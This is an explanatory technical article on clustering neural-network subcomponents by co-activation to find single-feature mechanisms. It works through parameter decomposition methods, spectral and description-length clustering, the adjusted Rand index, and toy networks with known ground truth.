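# Clustering Neural Network Components by Co-activation to Find Single-Feature Mechanisms

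## What is a single-feature mechanism, and why group components to find one?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers take trained neural networks apart to learn how they compute their outputs. Clustering by co-activation is one step in that work. A researcher breaks a network into many small pieces, records which pieces are needed to compute its output on each input, and groups the pieces that tend to be needed on the same inputs. The researcher hopes that each group is a mechanism, the part of the network's parameters (its learned weights) that carries out one distinct computation.

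A feature is one independently varying property of the input, and a single-feature mechanism serves exactly one feature. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether a group of components serves one feature or several. Small synthetic networks avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the features before training.

### Five features in two dimensions

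The standard small example comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input is a list of five numbers, and each number is a feature. On any given input a feature is active with probability p, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1; otherwise it is zero. This p is the feature probability, and features are sparse when p is small. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W with two rows and five columns, which squeezes five numbers into two. It then rebuilds the input from those two numbers:

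x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the two-dimensional hidden space.

What the network learns depends on p. Elhage and colleagues found that when features are dense and differ in importance, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. When all five are equally important and p = 0.05, it represents them all, as the corners of a regular pentagon. This is called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

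Two numbers can represent five features if the model can remove the interference between them. Suppose the columns have length one and are 72 degrees apart, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the constants b are added, output 1 is 1, the outputs for the two neighbouring features are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. These four unwanted values are the interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, a slightly negative b removes the small positive ones, and somewhat longer columns make up for what b subtracts from output 1.

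The scheme works well when features are rarely active together. If the five features are independent and p = 0.05, two or more of them are active on about 2% of inputs. At p = 0.5 this rises to 81%, so the overlaps do damage most of the time.

If feature 1 points along the first axis, the first of the two hidden units takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features in turn, so it responds to all of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. (Strictly, Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units whose axis is special, usually because an activation function follows, and the hidden units here have none.) Because some neurons are polysemantic, we can't find single-feature mechanisms simply by counting each neuron as one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.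 They accept that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is longer than necessary and that its units are polysemantic.

Braun and colleagues look for the mechanisms in the weights instead. Column 3 of W has an effect only when feature 3 is active. A matrix that copies column 3 and has zeros everywhere else can therefore replace W when only feature 3 is active, with hardly any change in the output. There are five such matrices, one per feature, and they add up to W exactly. Braun and colleagues call them "reasonable candidates" for the network's ground-truth mechanisms. That caution is appropriate, because the case for them rests on how the task works and nobody has observed them independently. If that argument holds, each matrix is a single-feature mechanism. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix, can't find these five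 matrices because W has two rows, which limits the decomposition to at most two parts.

### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition is the attempt to find parts like these in networks where nobody knows them beforehand. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the motive briefly: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The more recent methods write each weight matrix as a sum:

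W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix built from two vectors. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets these vectors as a direction v that the subcomponent reads and a direction u that it writes. Given an input x, the subcomponent computes the number vᵀx, which measures how much of v is present in x, and adds that amount of u to the output. In the pentagon, the subcomponent for feature 2 has v = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and u = (0.31, 0.95). The number of terms C can exceed the number of rows or columns, so five mechanisms can fit in a matrix with two rows.

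Any matrix has infinitely many splits of this kind, so something has to single out the good ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

1. The parts sum to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. On that input, the unneeded parts can go in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output stays the same.
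4. Each part involves as little computational machinery as possible.

The third requirement is that the output survive the removal of any combination of the unneeded parts, not only all of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that would pass the weaker test of removing them all. It has one invented part for each training input, which reproduces the correct output on that input and is declared needed only there, plus a last part that is never needed and makes the parts sum to the right total. This is only a lookup table of the training data, with no relation to how the network computes anything. It fails the stricter test because invented parts that are left in place interfere with the output on one another's inputs. The stricter test also counts two parts as needed if they push the output in opposite directions and cancel, since removing both changes nothing but removing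 only one changes the output.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could pass as a single part. Restricting parts to rank one helps, but a rank-one part can still serve two features. Suppose a network stores two features in a single hidden dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues observed. Then W = (1, −1) has rank one but serves both features. In some of Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions, a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether vᵀx was strongly positive or strongly negative. They added a penalty on subcomponents that the network needs often, to help break up such mixtures. Grouping can't separate a mixed subcomponent later, because it only joins subcomponents together.

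### Causal importance

This requires knowing which subcomponents the network needs on a given input. Testing every combination of removals is infeasible, so the method learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each input. At g = 0, any fraction of the subcomponent should be removable without affecting the output. At g = 1, none of it can be removed, and at g = 0.95, up to 5% can be.

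*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains these predictions together with the subcomponents. On every training input, a small auxiliary network outputs g for each subcomponent. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, runs the network with the altered weights, and penalizes any difference between the output and that of the target model, the trained network under study. A second penalty pushes every g towards zero. Together, the penalties keep g high only on inputs where shrinking the subcomponent would damage the output. Given twenty subcomponents for the pentagon network, the method found five that match the columns of W and shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing.

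The result is a large table with a row for each input and a column for each subcomponent. Two subcomponents co-activate when they are causally important on the same inputs. A subcomponent can read and write large values without being active in this sense, because later layers may cancel its effect and leave its causal importance low. The entries in the table are learned predictions, so errors in g carry over into any grouping based on them.

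### Why the pieces need grouping

In W of the pentagon network, each subcomponent is already a complete mechanism and there is nothing to group. That is a lucky case.

A subcomponent lies in one weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, which may involve many neurons in several layers. The stored fact is still one mechanism because the network uses all of it or none of it. A method that decomposes each matrix separately will split it into pieces.

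A single mechanism can also span several subcomponents of the same matrix, because each subcomponent has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a two-by-two identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, into the middle of the pentagon network. This matrix has rank two, so no single subcomponent can reproduce it. Their method found two subcomponents, and the network needs both on almost every input. Countless other pairs would add up to the same matrix, so neither subcomponent means much alone, and the mechanism is their sum.

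Grouping the identity matrix's two subcomponents is correct, and the group is a real mechanism, but all five features pass through it. A clustering can therefore recover every mechanism in a network perfectly and still contain groups that are not single-feature mechanisms.

Braun and colleagues introduced the earliest of the three main methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which has no grouping step and learns parameter components directly. Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can span several layers and have any rank. But this also means that a hundred components take up a hundred times the memory of the network itself. APD also requires the user to guess in advance how many components an average input needs, and its results are very sensitive to that guess. It estimates which components matter from gradients, which are often poor predictors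 of the effect of removing a component.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the 2025 method with random multipliers, replaced the whole-network vectors with subcomponents and the guess with learned causal importance. These changes made decomposition much less fragile and meant it needed much less computation, but the subcomponents then had to be assembled into parameter components. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this by inspection because they knew the mechanisms of their test networks, but they said that other networks would need an explicit clustering algorithm. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the 2026 successor, supplies one. Its other main changes are the penalty on frequently needed subcomponents and a harder test of the third requirement, in which an optimiser searches for the most harmful removals in addition to the random ones.

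### What a good group looks like

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for grouping by co-activation because parameters that a network keeps using together on different inputs may belong to one mechanism. Suppose two subcomponents both serve a feature with p = 0.05, and the network needs them exactly when the feature is active. They are then important together on 5% of inputs. If they instead serve different, independent features, each with p = 0.05, they are important together on only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of inputs. The inference relies on that independence, because two features that always appeared together would produce the same co-activation pattern as one.

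If the aim is one feature per group, a cluster can be wrong in two ways. It may mix subcomponents that serve different features, or it may hold only some of the subcomponents that serve one feature, with the rest in another cluster. An algorithm that merges more readily tends to make the first error more often and the second less often.

Where the true grouping is available, a single score can cover both errors. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same items by looking at pairs. Goodfire, the company where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey work, uses it to score clusters of subcomponents against known mechanism labels. Suppose there are three features, a, b and c, with two subcomponents each. Six items make fifteen pairs, and three of those pairs belong together. The plain Rand index is the share of the fifteen pairs on which the two groupings agree, whether they agree that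 the pair belongs together or that it does not. The adjusted version is

ARI = (correct − expected) / (maximum − expected)

where "correct" is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. "Expected" is the number that chance would give, namely the true pairs times the proposed pairs, divided by all pairs. "Maximum" is the average of the true and the proposed pairs.

If a clustering merges a with b, it proposes seven pairs and gets all three true ones. The expected number is 3 × 7 / 15 = 1.4 and the maximum is 5, so the ARI is 1.6 / 3.6 ≈ 0.44. The same calculation for some other groupings gives:

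| Proposed grouping | Pairs proposed | Correct pairs | Rand index | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁a₂, b₁b₂, c₁c₂ (the truth) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| a₁a₂b₁b₂, c₁c₂ (mixes two features) | 7 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁b₂, c₁c₂ (splits one feature) | 2 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| all six together | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| all six apart | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| a₁b₁, b₂c₁, c₂a₂ (every pair wrong) | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

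The fifth row shows why the Rand index needs adjusting. A procedure that groups nothing gets a Rand index of 0.80 because most pairs belong apart, but its ARI is zero. An ARI below zero is worse than chance. An intermediate value does not show which kind of error produced it, so a reader who sees 0.6 still has to look at the clusters. The score also depends on what the labels stand for. If they mark mechanisms, as in the identity-matrix network, a clustering can have an ARI of 1 even when one of its groups serves all five features.

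## How does co-activation clustering work?

A co-activation clustering algorithm takes the table of causal importances, which has one column per subcomponent, and returns a list of groups. It doesn't use the weights directly, so two subcomponents that read the same direction in the same matrix end up in the same group only if they also tend to be causally important on the same inputs.

Two algorithms use the table to group subcomponents in quite different ways. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes correlating every pair of columns and then splitting the resulting network of correlations into groups. Bushnaq and colleagues' method for VPD defines a score for every possible grouping, where lower is better, and looks for a low-scoring one by merging groups two at a time.

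A tiny example is enough to follow both. Suppose a network handles two features, A and B, and each has one subcomponent in each of two layers. A1 and A2 serve feature A, while B1 and B2 serve feature B. Every causal importance is exactly 0 or 1, and there are ten inputs:

| Inputs | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inputs with A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 inputs with B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
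| 1 input with both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 inputs with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct grouping puts A1 with A2 and B1 with B2.

### Correlating the columns and cutting the graph

The ICLR paper's abstract lists three steps (Pearson correlation, a similarity graph and spectral clustering) but does not specify their settings. The settings below come from textbook spectral clustering.

The Pearson correlation between subcomponents i and j is

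r_ij = Σ(g_i − ḡ_i)(g_j − ḡ_j) / √[Σ(g_i − ḡ_i)² × Σ(g_j − ḡ_j)²]

where g_i is the causal importance of subcomponent i on an input, ḡ_i is its average, and the sums run over all inputs. The result is 1 when two columns rise and fall together exactly, and it is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. A1 and A2 have identical columns, so their correlation is 1. A1 and B1 each average 0.4. If they were independent, they would both be active on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of inputs, but they are both active on only 10%. The difference is −0.06, and dividing it by the variance of each column, 0.24, gives a correlation of −0.25.

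Correlation therefore measures overlap relative to what chance would produce. Take two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, each on a share p of inputs, and let co be the share of one's active inputs on which the other is active too. Then, if importances are 0 or 1,

r = (co − p) / (1 − p)

For rare features r and co are almost the same number, and for common ones they come apart.

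A subcomponent that the network needs on every input, or on none, has a constant column, so the formula divides zero by zero. A researcher has to leave these subcomponents out or handle them separately.

The correlations define a graph in which each subcomponent is a node and the line between two nodes has a weight, called the affinity, that measures how similar they are. Standard spectral clustering needs affinities of zero or more, so a negative correlation like the −0.25 can't be used directly. Options include replacing negative correlations with zero, taking absolute values, and rescaling r to (1 + r)/2, which maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the range from 0 to 1.

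Setting negative correlations between causal importances to zero is more natural than taking their absolute values. A negative correlation means that two subcomponents tend to matter on different inputs, so taking its absolute value would wrongly count them as similar. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) contains a proof that, under stated conditions and with high probability, an affinity built from absolute values falls into clean blocks and spectral clustering recovers the true groups. But the values in that proof are coefficients for rebuilding one vector from others in the same group, and a large negative coefficient is as good a sign of shared membership as a large positive one.

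Cutting the graph is the least intuitive step. Write a_ij for the affinity between nodes i and j, put these numbers in a matrix A, and let D be the diagonal matrix holding each node's total affinity. The matrix L = D − A is the graph's Laplacian. If each node i gets a number x_i, then

xᵀLx = Σ a_ij (x_i − x_j)²

with the sum taken once over each pair. This quantity is small when strongly linked nodes have similar numbers. Giving every node the same number makes it zero, which is no help in telling groups apart. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues supply further sets of numbers, at right angles to one another, that keep the sum as low as possible. The algorithm takes the first K of these eigenvectors, so that each node has K coordinates, and hands the coordinates to k-means, a simple procedure that places K centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.

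With negative correlations set to zero, the example graph has one line from A1 to A2, another from B1 to B2, and nothing between the pairs. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. We can choose (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the eigenvectors for the two zeros. Their entries give the coordinates for clustering, which put A1 and A2 at (1, 0) and B1 and B2 at (0, 1), so K-means with K = 2 easily separates the two pairs.

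In real graphs, stray correlations link almost every node to every other, so following links from node to node would put the whole network in one group. The main reason to use eigenvectors instead is that weak stray links change them only slightly, as long as the true groups are strongly connected internally.

The researcher still has to supply K. If K = 3, the algorithm has to split one of the two features in the example, and if K = 1 it has to join them. A common rule of thumb is to list the eigenvalues in increasing order and put K at the largest gap, because a graph made of K separate pieces has exactly K eigenvalues equal to zero. The answer depends on what happened to the negative correlations:

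| Treatment of r = −0.25 | Affinity between A and B | Eigenvalues | K at the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Absolute value | 0.25 | 0, 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 2 |
| Rescale to (1 + r)/2 | 0.375 | 0, 1.5, 2.75, 2.75 | 1 |

All three treatments give the right groups if the researcher already knows that K is 2. When K is unknown, rescaling puts every subcomponent in one group. Rescaling turns a correlation of zero into an affinity of 0.5, so unrelated subcomponents count as half similar.

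### Putting a cost on each grouping

Bushnaq and colleagues first make the table binary by setting every causal importance above a threshold τ (0.01 by default) to 1 and the rest to 0. They then count a group as active on an input if at least one of its members is. They describe this rule as somewhat conservative. If a group's members can be removed in any combination, their sum can be removed too, but the reverse need not hold, because members can cancel each other out. The rule can therefore overstate how often a group is necessary.

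The method rests on the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the shortest one. For a grouping into k groups, the cost is

cost = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where s_i is the number of inputs on which group i is active and r_i is its rank, which the method takes to be the number of subcomponents in it. In a language model every token position counts as a separate input. The constant α is for the researcher to choose.

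Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms by imagining two people who receive descriptions of what the network does. The first receives a description of the whole dataset, along with a list of all the groups. The list is sent only once, so its length is negligible for a large dataset and is left out of the calculation. Identifying each active group on the list then takes log₂ k bits. The second person receives a description of a single input and has no list, so the sender must transmit the matrices of every active group, and the message gets longer as their rank increases. With fewer groups, each takes fewer bits to identify, but the sender must transmit all the members of a large group whenever any of them is active.

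Without the second term the method would be useless. A single group needs no name, because log₂ 1 = 0, so with α = 0 the cheapest grouping is always the whole network in one piece. In the example, each of the four subcomponents is active on four inputs, and merging in the right order gives:

| Groups | k | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 all separate | 4 | 32 + 16α | |
| A1A2, B1, B2 | 3 | 19.0 + 16α | −13.0 |
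| A1A2, B1B2 | 2 | 8 + 16α | −11.0 |
| A1A2B1B2 | 1 | 28α | 12α − 8 |

The α term stays at 16α through the two correct merges. A1 and A2 are active on exactly the same inputs, so a person who receives one always needs the other, and merging them adds nothing to any message. The last merge raises the term to 28α, because the combined group is active on seven inputs and has rank 4. On the six inputs with only one feature, the sender now transmits two matrices that the network did not need. The method rejects this merge only if the increase of 12α is greater than the saving of eight bits, which happens when α is above 2/3.

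### Merging step by step

There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so the algorithm builds one step by step. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It then calculates how much each possible merger would change the cost, carries one out, and repeats.

There is a snag in the published formula for that change. Bushnaq and colleagues define s_ij as the number of inputs on which groups i and j are both active, and these numbers form their co-activation matrix. They then use the same symbol in the merge formula, where it has to stand for the activity of the merged group. By their own rule, a merged group is active when either of its parts is. Bushnaq and colleagues print the same definition and formula in the online version of May 2026. Separate symbols clear this up. Let c_ij count the inputs on which both groups are active and u_ij those on which at least one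 is, so that u_ij = s_i + s_j − c_ij. With S for the total of all the s_i, merging i and j changes the cost by

(S − s_i − s_j) log₂((k − 1)/k)
+ u_ij log₂(k − 1) − (s_i + s_j) log₂ k
+ α[u_ij (r_i + r_j) − s_i r_i − s_j r_j]

The first line is the reduction in the information needed to name all the other groups, whose names get slightly shorter because the list has one fewer entry. The second is the change in the information needed to name the two groups, and the third is the change in the amount of matrix to transmit.

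Using c instead of u in the formula reverses the algorithm's behaviour. At the start of the example, merging A1 with A2 changes the cost by −13.0 under either reading, since the two are always active together. With u, merging A1 with B1 changes it by −8.2 + 6α, which correctly makes this the worse choice. With c, the change is −17.7 − 6α, so the algorithm would merge A1 with B1 first, because the formula then lowers the cost of merging groups that don't overlap. The rule that Bushnaq and colleagues derive for choosing α also follows only with u, so they almost certainly meant u.

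The rank term makes a smaller approximation by adding the ranks of the two groups, although the true rank of the combined matrices can be lower. For example, if two subcomponents of one matrix read the same direction v and write u₁ and u₂, their sum is (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ, which still has rank one. The algorithm counts the rank as two, so it is slightly less likely to merge them than it should be.

Always choosing the merge that looks best at the time can lead to a poor grouping later, so Bushnaq and colleagues add randomness. They rank all candidate pairs from best to worst, starting at J = 0, and pick one with probability proportional to exp(−γJ), where γ = 0.2. When there are many candidates, the best has an 18% chance of being picked, the top five together have 63%, and the top ten have 86%. The probabilities depend only on rank, so a pair that is far worse than the one above it is as likely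 to be picked as it would be if it were almost as good.

This works badly on very small problems. In the example, two of the six possible first mergers are right, and with γ = 0.2 the algorithm picks one of them only 47% of the time. It reaches the correct two groups about 19% of the time, whereas always taking the best-scoring merger would reach them every time. A network with thousands of subcomponents offers many good mergers early in a run, so it matters little which of the top ten the algorithm takes. Towards the end, good mergers become scarce and wrong ones more likely. The algorithm never undoes a merger, so a run cannot recover from a wrong one. Running it several times and keeping the best-scoring result would be an obvious safeguard, though Bushnaq and colleagues do not describe one.

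The algorithm keeps merging until only one group is left. Bushnaq and colleagues then find the point where the change in cost went from negative to positive, and keep the groups from that point. In the example with α = 1 and the mergers in the right order, the changes are −13.0, −11.0 and +4, so they would keep the two correct groups. With α = 0.5, the last change is −2 and all the components end up in one group. Random selection complicates this rule, because an unlucky early merger can raise the cost while many good ones remain. If α = 2 and the first merger joins A1 to B1, for example, the cost rises by 3.8. The change can then cross zero more than once, and the rule does not determine which crossing to use.

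### Choosing α

Since α decides where merging stops, it largely decides how many groups there are. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a rule for two rank-one groups that are equally active. If k is large, they say, merging the two lowers the cost when

α < [co / (1 − co)] × (log₂ k) / 2

where co is again the share of one group's active inputs on which the other is active too. Turned around, a given α sets the overlap that a merger requires. With 1,024 groups, log₂ k is 10. The rule then allows a merger at α = 1 if co is above 17%, at α = 5 if it is above 50%, and at α = 45 if it is above 90%. The required overlap rises as merging goes on and k falls. It also rises with the size of the groups: two groups of rank 5 need 50% overlap at α = 1, because there is more to transmit unnecessarily.

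The rule treats log₂(k − 1) and log₂ k as equal, but the difference can matter. Removing one of 1,024 groups shortens each name by only 0.0014 bits, but the saving applies to every active group on every input. Suppose the average group is active on 1,000 inputs, so that S is about a million. Any merger then saves about 1,440 bits on names. Consider two rank-one groups that are active on 100 inputs each and never together. Merging them adds 200α bits for transmitting matrices, so the merger reduces the total whenever α is below 7.2. Under the published rule, these groups would never be merged, because co is zero.

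Groups that are rarer than average can therefore merge without any co-activation. Merging two subcomponents that are never active carries no penalty for any α. The effect is much weaker for groups of average frequency, and an α above about 0.72 keeps two of them apart if they never overlap. The problem is mostly absent in a synthetic network whose features are all equally common, but it occurs in a language model, where some subcomponents are far rarer than others. The algorithm tends to make the mergers with the largest total saving first, so stopping it before the zero crossing would avoid some of these accidental groups.

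### What the researcher has to decide

Neither method finds the number of mechanisms unaided. The spectral method needs the number of groups, K, and the description-length method needs a threshold and α, which sets roughly how much two groups must overlap before they count as one. A researcher may have a view on α without knowing how many mechanisms there are, but nobody knows K even roughly for a language model. The correlation used in the spectral method also subtracts the overlap that independent features would have by chance, while the description-length cost does not. This difference matters more when features are denser.

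The threshold τ can change which subcomponents appear to belong together. Suppose that in the example B1 has a causal importance of 0.02, instead of 0, on the three inputs with A alone. Its correlation with A1 only changes from −0.25 to −0.24. At τ = 0.01, however, B1 counts as fully active on those three inputs. It is then active on seven inputs, including all four on which A1 is active, and merging it with A1 changes the description length by the same amount as merging it with B2, its real partner. At τ = 0.1, this doesn't happen because B1 counts as inactive on those three inputs.

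Such small leftover values do occur. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on causal importance too high in one SPD experiment, an output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, and many of these had small importances on inputs for other features. In the VPD work, Bushnaq and colleagues say that "very small firings that aren't meaningful" make it hard to choose a cutoff for deciding which subcomponents are in use. They use a threshold of 0.1 when collecting example texts to label a subcomponent, ten times the default for clustering. The higher threshold may suit clustering better too. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a Goodfire-published comparison of ten affinities, Mayner found that binary co-activation matched the known mechanisms more closely at 0.1 than at 0.01, and that unthresholded importances did slightly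 better still.

On synthetic networks, a researcher can set K to the true number of mechanisms, as Mayner did for the main scores. This makes the comparison between affinities fair, because each gets the same help, but it raises all their scores above what they would get on an unfamiliar network. Mayner had no true number for a language model with 67 million parameters, so Mayner tried six values of K between 128 and 4,096 and measured how much the model's next-token predictions worsened when only some of the clusters were left switched on. The two smallest values gave no valid comparison. Of the others, K = 1,024 worsened predictions the least, with an average score of 0.0080, against 0.0094 for 512 and 0.0107 for 2,048. Those scores are averages over co-activation and two other affinities, so 1,024 is not necessarily the best value for co-activation alone. The test also favours clusters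 that compress the model well, and a cluster can do that while serving several features that often occur together.

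## Which test networks have known mechanisms, and how sure are we of them?

The ARI compares a clustering with the correct grouping, so it means little unless somebody knows what the correct grouping is. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues worked with seven small trained networks whose mechanisms they could name or argue for. The last column gives the mechanisms that Bushnaq and colleagues ended up accepting:

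| Network | Features | Narrow part | p | Accepted mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 in 2 | 5 | 2 dimensions | 0.05 | 5 single-feature |
| Superposition, 40 in 10 | 40 | 10 dimensions | 0.05 | 40 single-feature |
| 5 in 2 with identity layer | 5 | 2 dimensions | 0.05 | 5 single-feature, 1 shared (rank 2) |
| 40 in 10 with identity layer | 40 | 10 dimensions | 0.05 | 40 single-feature, 1 shared (rank 10) |
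| Residual, one layer | 100 | 50 neurons | 0.01 | 100 single-feature, 1 shared (rank 50) |
| Residual, two layers | 100 | 25 + 25 neurons | 0.01 | 100 single-feature, 1 shared (rank 50) |
| Residual, three layers | 102 | 17 + 17 + 17 neurons | 0.01 | 102 single-feature, 1 shared (rank 51) |

Only the two- and three-layer networks have single-feature mechanisms that need to be assembled from several subcomponents. In the other five networks, each feature's mechanism is a single subcomponent, and the only subcomponents that need joining belong to a matrix that all the features share.

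### The superposition networks

The 5-in-2 network is the pentagon from earlier, and the 40-in-10 network uses the same formula with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions. An input to the larger network has two active features on average, and 60% of inputs have at least two, compared with 2% for the pentagon. The larger network was still easier to decompose with APD. Braun and colleagues found training on the pentagon very brittle, which they attributed to the heavy interference in two dimensions.

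Two measures show how well a method recovers the columns of W. Both match each column with the component whose corresponding column is closest to it in direction. The mean max cosine similarity is the average cosine between each true column and its match, and the mean L2 ratio is the average ratio of the match's length to the true column's length. Both are 1 for perfect recovery.

| Network | APD cosine | APD length | SPD cosine | SPD length |
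|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2 with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10 with identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD and SPD both get the directions right, but APD's components are 7% to 11% too short. APD penalizes the size of a component's singular values to keep its rank low, and this probably shrinks the component. SPD instead penalizes causal importance, which does not push subcomponents to be smaller.

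An undecomposed copy of W would score 1 on both measures, because each of its columns matches perfectly, so a perfect score doesn't by itself show that the features were separated. A rank-one SPD subcomponent can match two columns of W only if they lie along the same line, as when a network stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. No two columns of the pentagon do. For the larger network with an identity layer, the number of subcomponents also suggests that SPD didn't merge features. Bushnaq and colleagues found 50 of non-negligible size, which is the expected 40 for W plus 10 for the identity matrix. If SPD had merged two features into one subcomponent, there should have been fewer.

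Bushnaq and colleagues added the identity layer to test whether parameter decomposition avoids a fault of methods that decompose activations instead of weights. When a layer only applies a linear map, these methods can keep finding more and finer features as the researcher raises the number allowed. A parameter decomposition should stop, because its parts have to add up to the original matrix. SPD stopped at two subcomponents in the small network and ten in the large one. APD did not find the right mechanisms.

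The identity layer is also unusually good ground truth because the researchers put it there themselves. We have no independent record of what training put into the columns of W, so for those we rely only on the strong argument that a column has no effect unless its feature is active.

Braun and colleagues built one network entirely by hand, so its mechanisms are certain. It has two layers and approximates four trigonometric functions of a number x, each with its own ten neurons. Four control inputs, each on with probability 0.05, select which functions to add up. APD struggled on this network, and small changes in its settings caused large changes in the result. Even in an example that Braun and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, some components contained weights that the original network lacked, and some output weights were in the wrong component. They suspect that hand-written weights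 are harder for APD than trained ones. Bushnaq and colleagues did not include this network among their targets for SPD.

### A hundred features and fifty neurons

The residual network has to compute something with its features as well as store them. Each of its 100 features takes a value between −1 and 1 when active, and the correct output for feature i is

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

A fixed random matrix W_E gives each feature a direction of length one in the 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A hidden layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes input from the stream through the matrix W_in and adds its output back through W_out. The transpose of W_E then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The stream already carries x, so the hidden layer only has to add ReLU(x).

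A single neuron can compute ReLU for a single feature, so the naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. The trained network instead appears to treat all 100 features roughly alike, using several neurons for each. Its accuracy is limited. When feature 42 has the value 1, for example, the output is about 1.6 instead of 2.

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components, since some drop out during training, and it learned one for each of the 100 features. When they switched off a random half of the components, the error rose only a little if the components for the active features stayed on, but a lot if those were switched off too. Some components also did part of the computation for a second feature. When APD could use an average of 1.28 components per input, it spread some features over several components, but when it could use only 1, more components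 computed two features in full.

SPD found 100 subcomponents in W_in, each needed for a different feature. The match with individual features is better evidence than the total, which proves little because Bushnaq and colleagues had allowed exactly 100 subcomponents. When they set one feature to 0.75 and the rest to zero, only that feature's subcomponent in W_in became important. The subcomponent also used the same neurons as the original network did for that feature, in nearly the same proportions.

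### Two readings of the output matrix

APD and SPD decompose W_out differently. APD split it into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important together even when only one feature was active. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, and after seeing SPD's result they concluded that W_out is a single mechanism of rank 50.

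Under the APD interpretation, each feature has its own part of W_in, which sends it to certain neurons, and its own part of W_out, which carries their results to the right output. All the network's mechanisms would then be single-feature mechanisms. Under the SPD interpretation, W_out works like the identity layer and carries whatever the neurons produce, regardless of feature.

The sizes of the matrices favour the shared channel. W_in reads from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 directions can be nearly at right angles, so a subcomponent can respond to one feature and ignore the others. W_out reads from only 50 neurons, where at most 50 directions can be at right angles. If W_out had 100 subcomponents, the one for feature 7 would generally respond to feature 42 as well. The pentagon network has a similar overlap, but its ReLU removes most of it, and no ReLU follows W_out. Removing the subcomponent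 for feature 7 would therefore disturb the output when only feature 42 is active, so by SPD's definition that subcomponent is needed on that input.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice for the number of components per input, and the arithmetic supports them. An average input has one active feature, and 63% of inputs have at least one. If the network needs one component per active feature, plus a shared W_out whenever any feature is active, it needs an average of 1.63 components per input. APD used 1.28, which is too few to include the shared mechanism.

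SPD's answer also depends on a setting. When the penalty on causal importance was too high, this network's W_out split into roughly one subcomponent per feature, which resembles APD's split. But the importances also dropped far below 1, and the decomposed network reproduced the original's outputs badly, which is a good reason to reject that result. The shared reading is more likely, but accepting it means that part of the "known" answer for this network comes from SPD, the method whose output the clustering is supposed to organise.

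### Mechanisms that cross layers

The two- and three-layer networks do the same task with their neurons divided between hidden layers, each with its own input and output matrix. In SPD's decomposition, each feature had a subcomponent in every input matrix, so its mechanism has two or three subcomponents, one in each layer. The output matrices formed one shared mechanism across all the layers. APD could handle two layers, though more of its components served two features than in the one-layer network. Bushnaq and colleagues report that it struggled with more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

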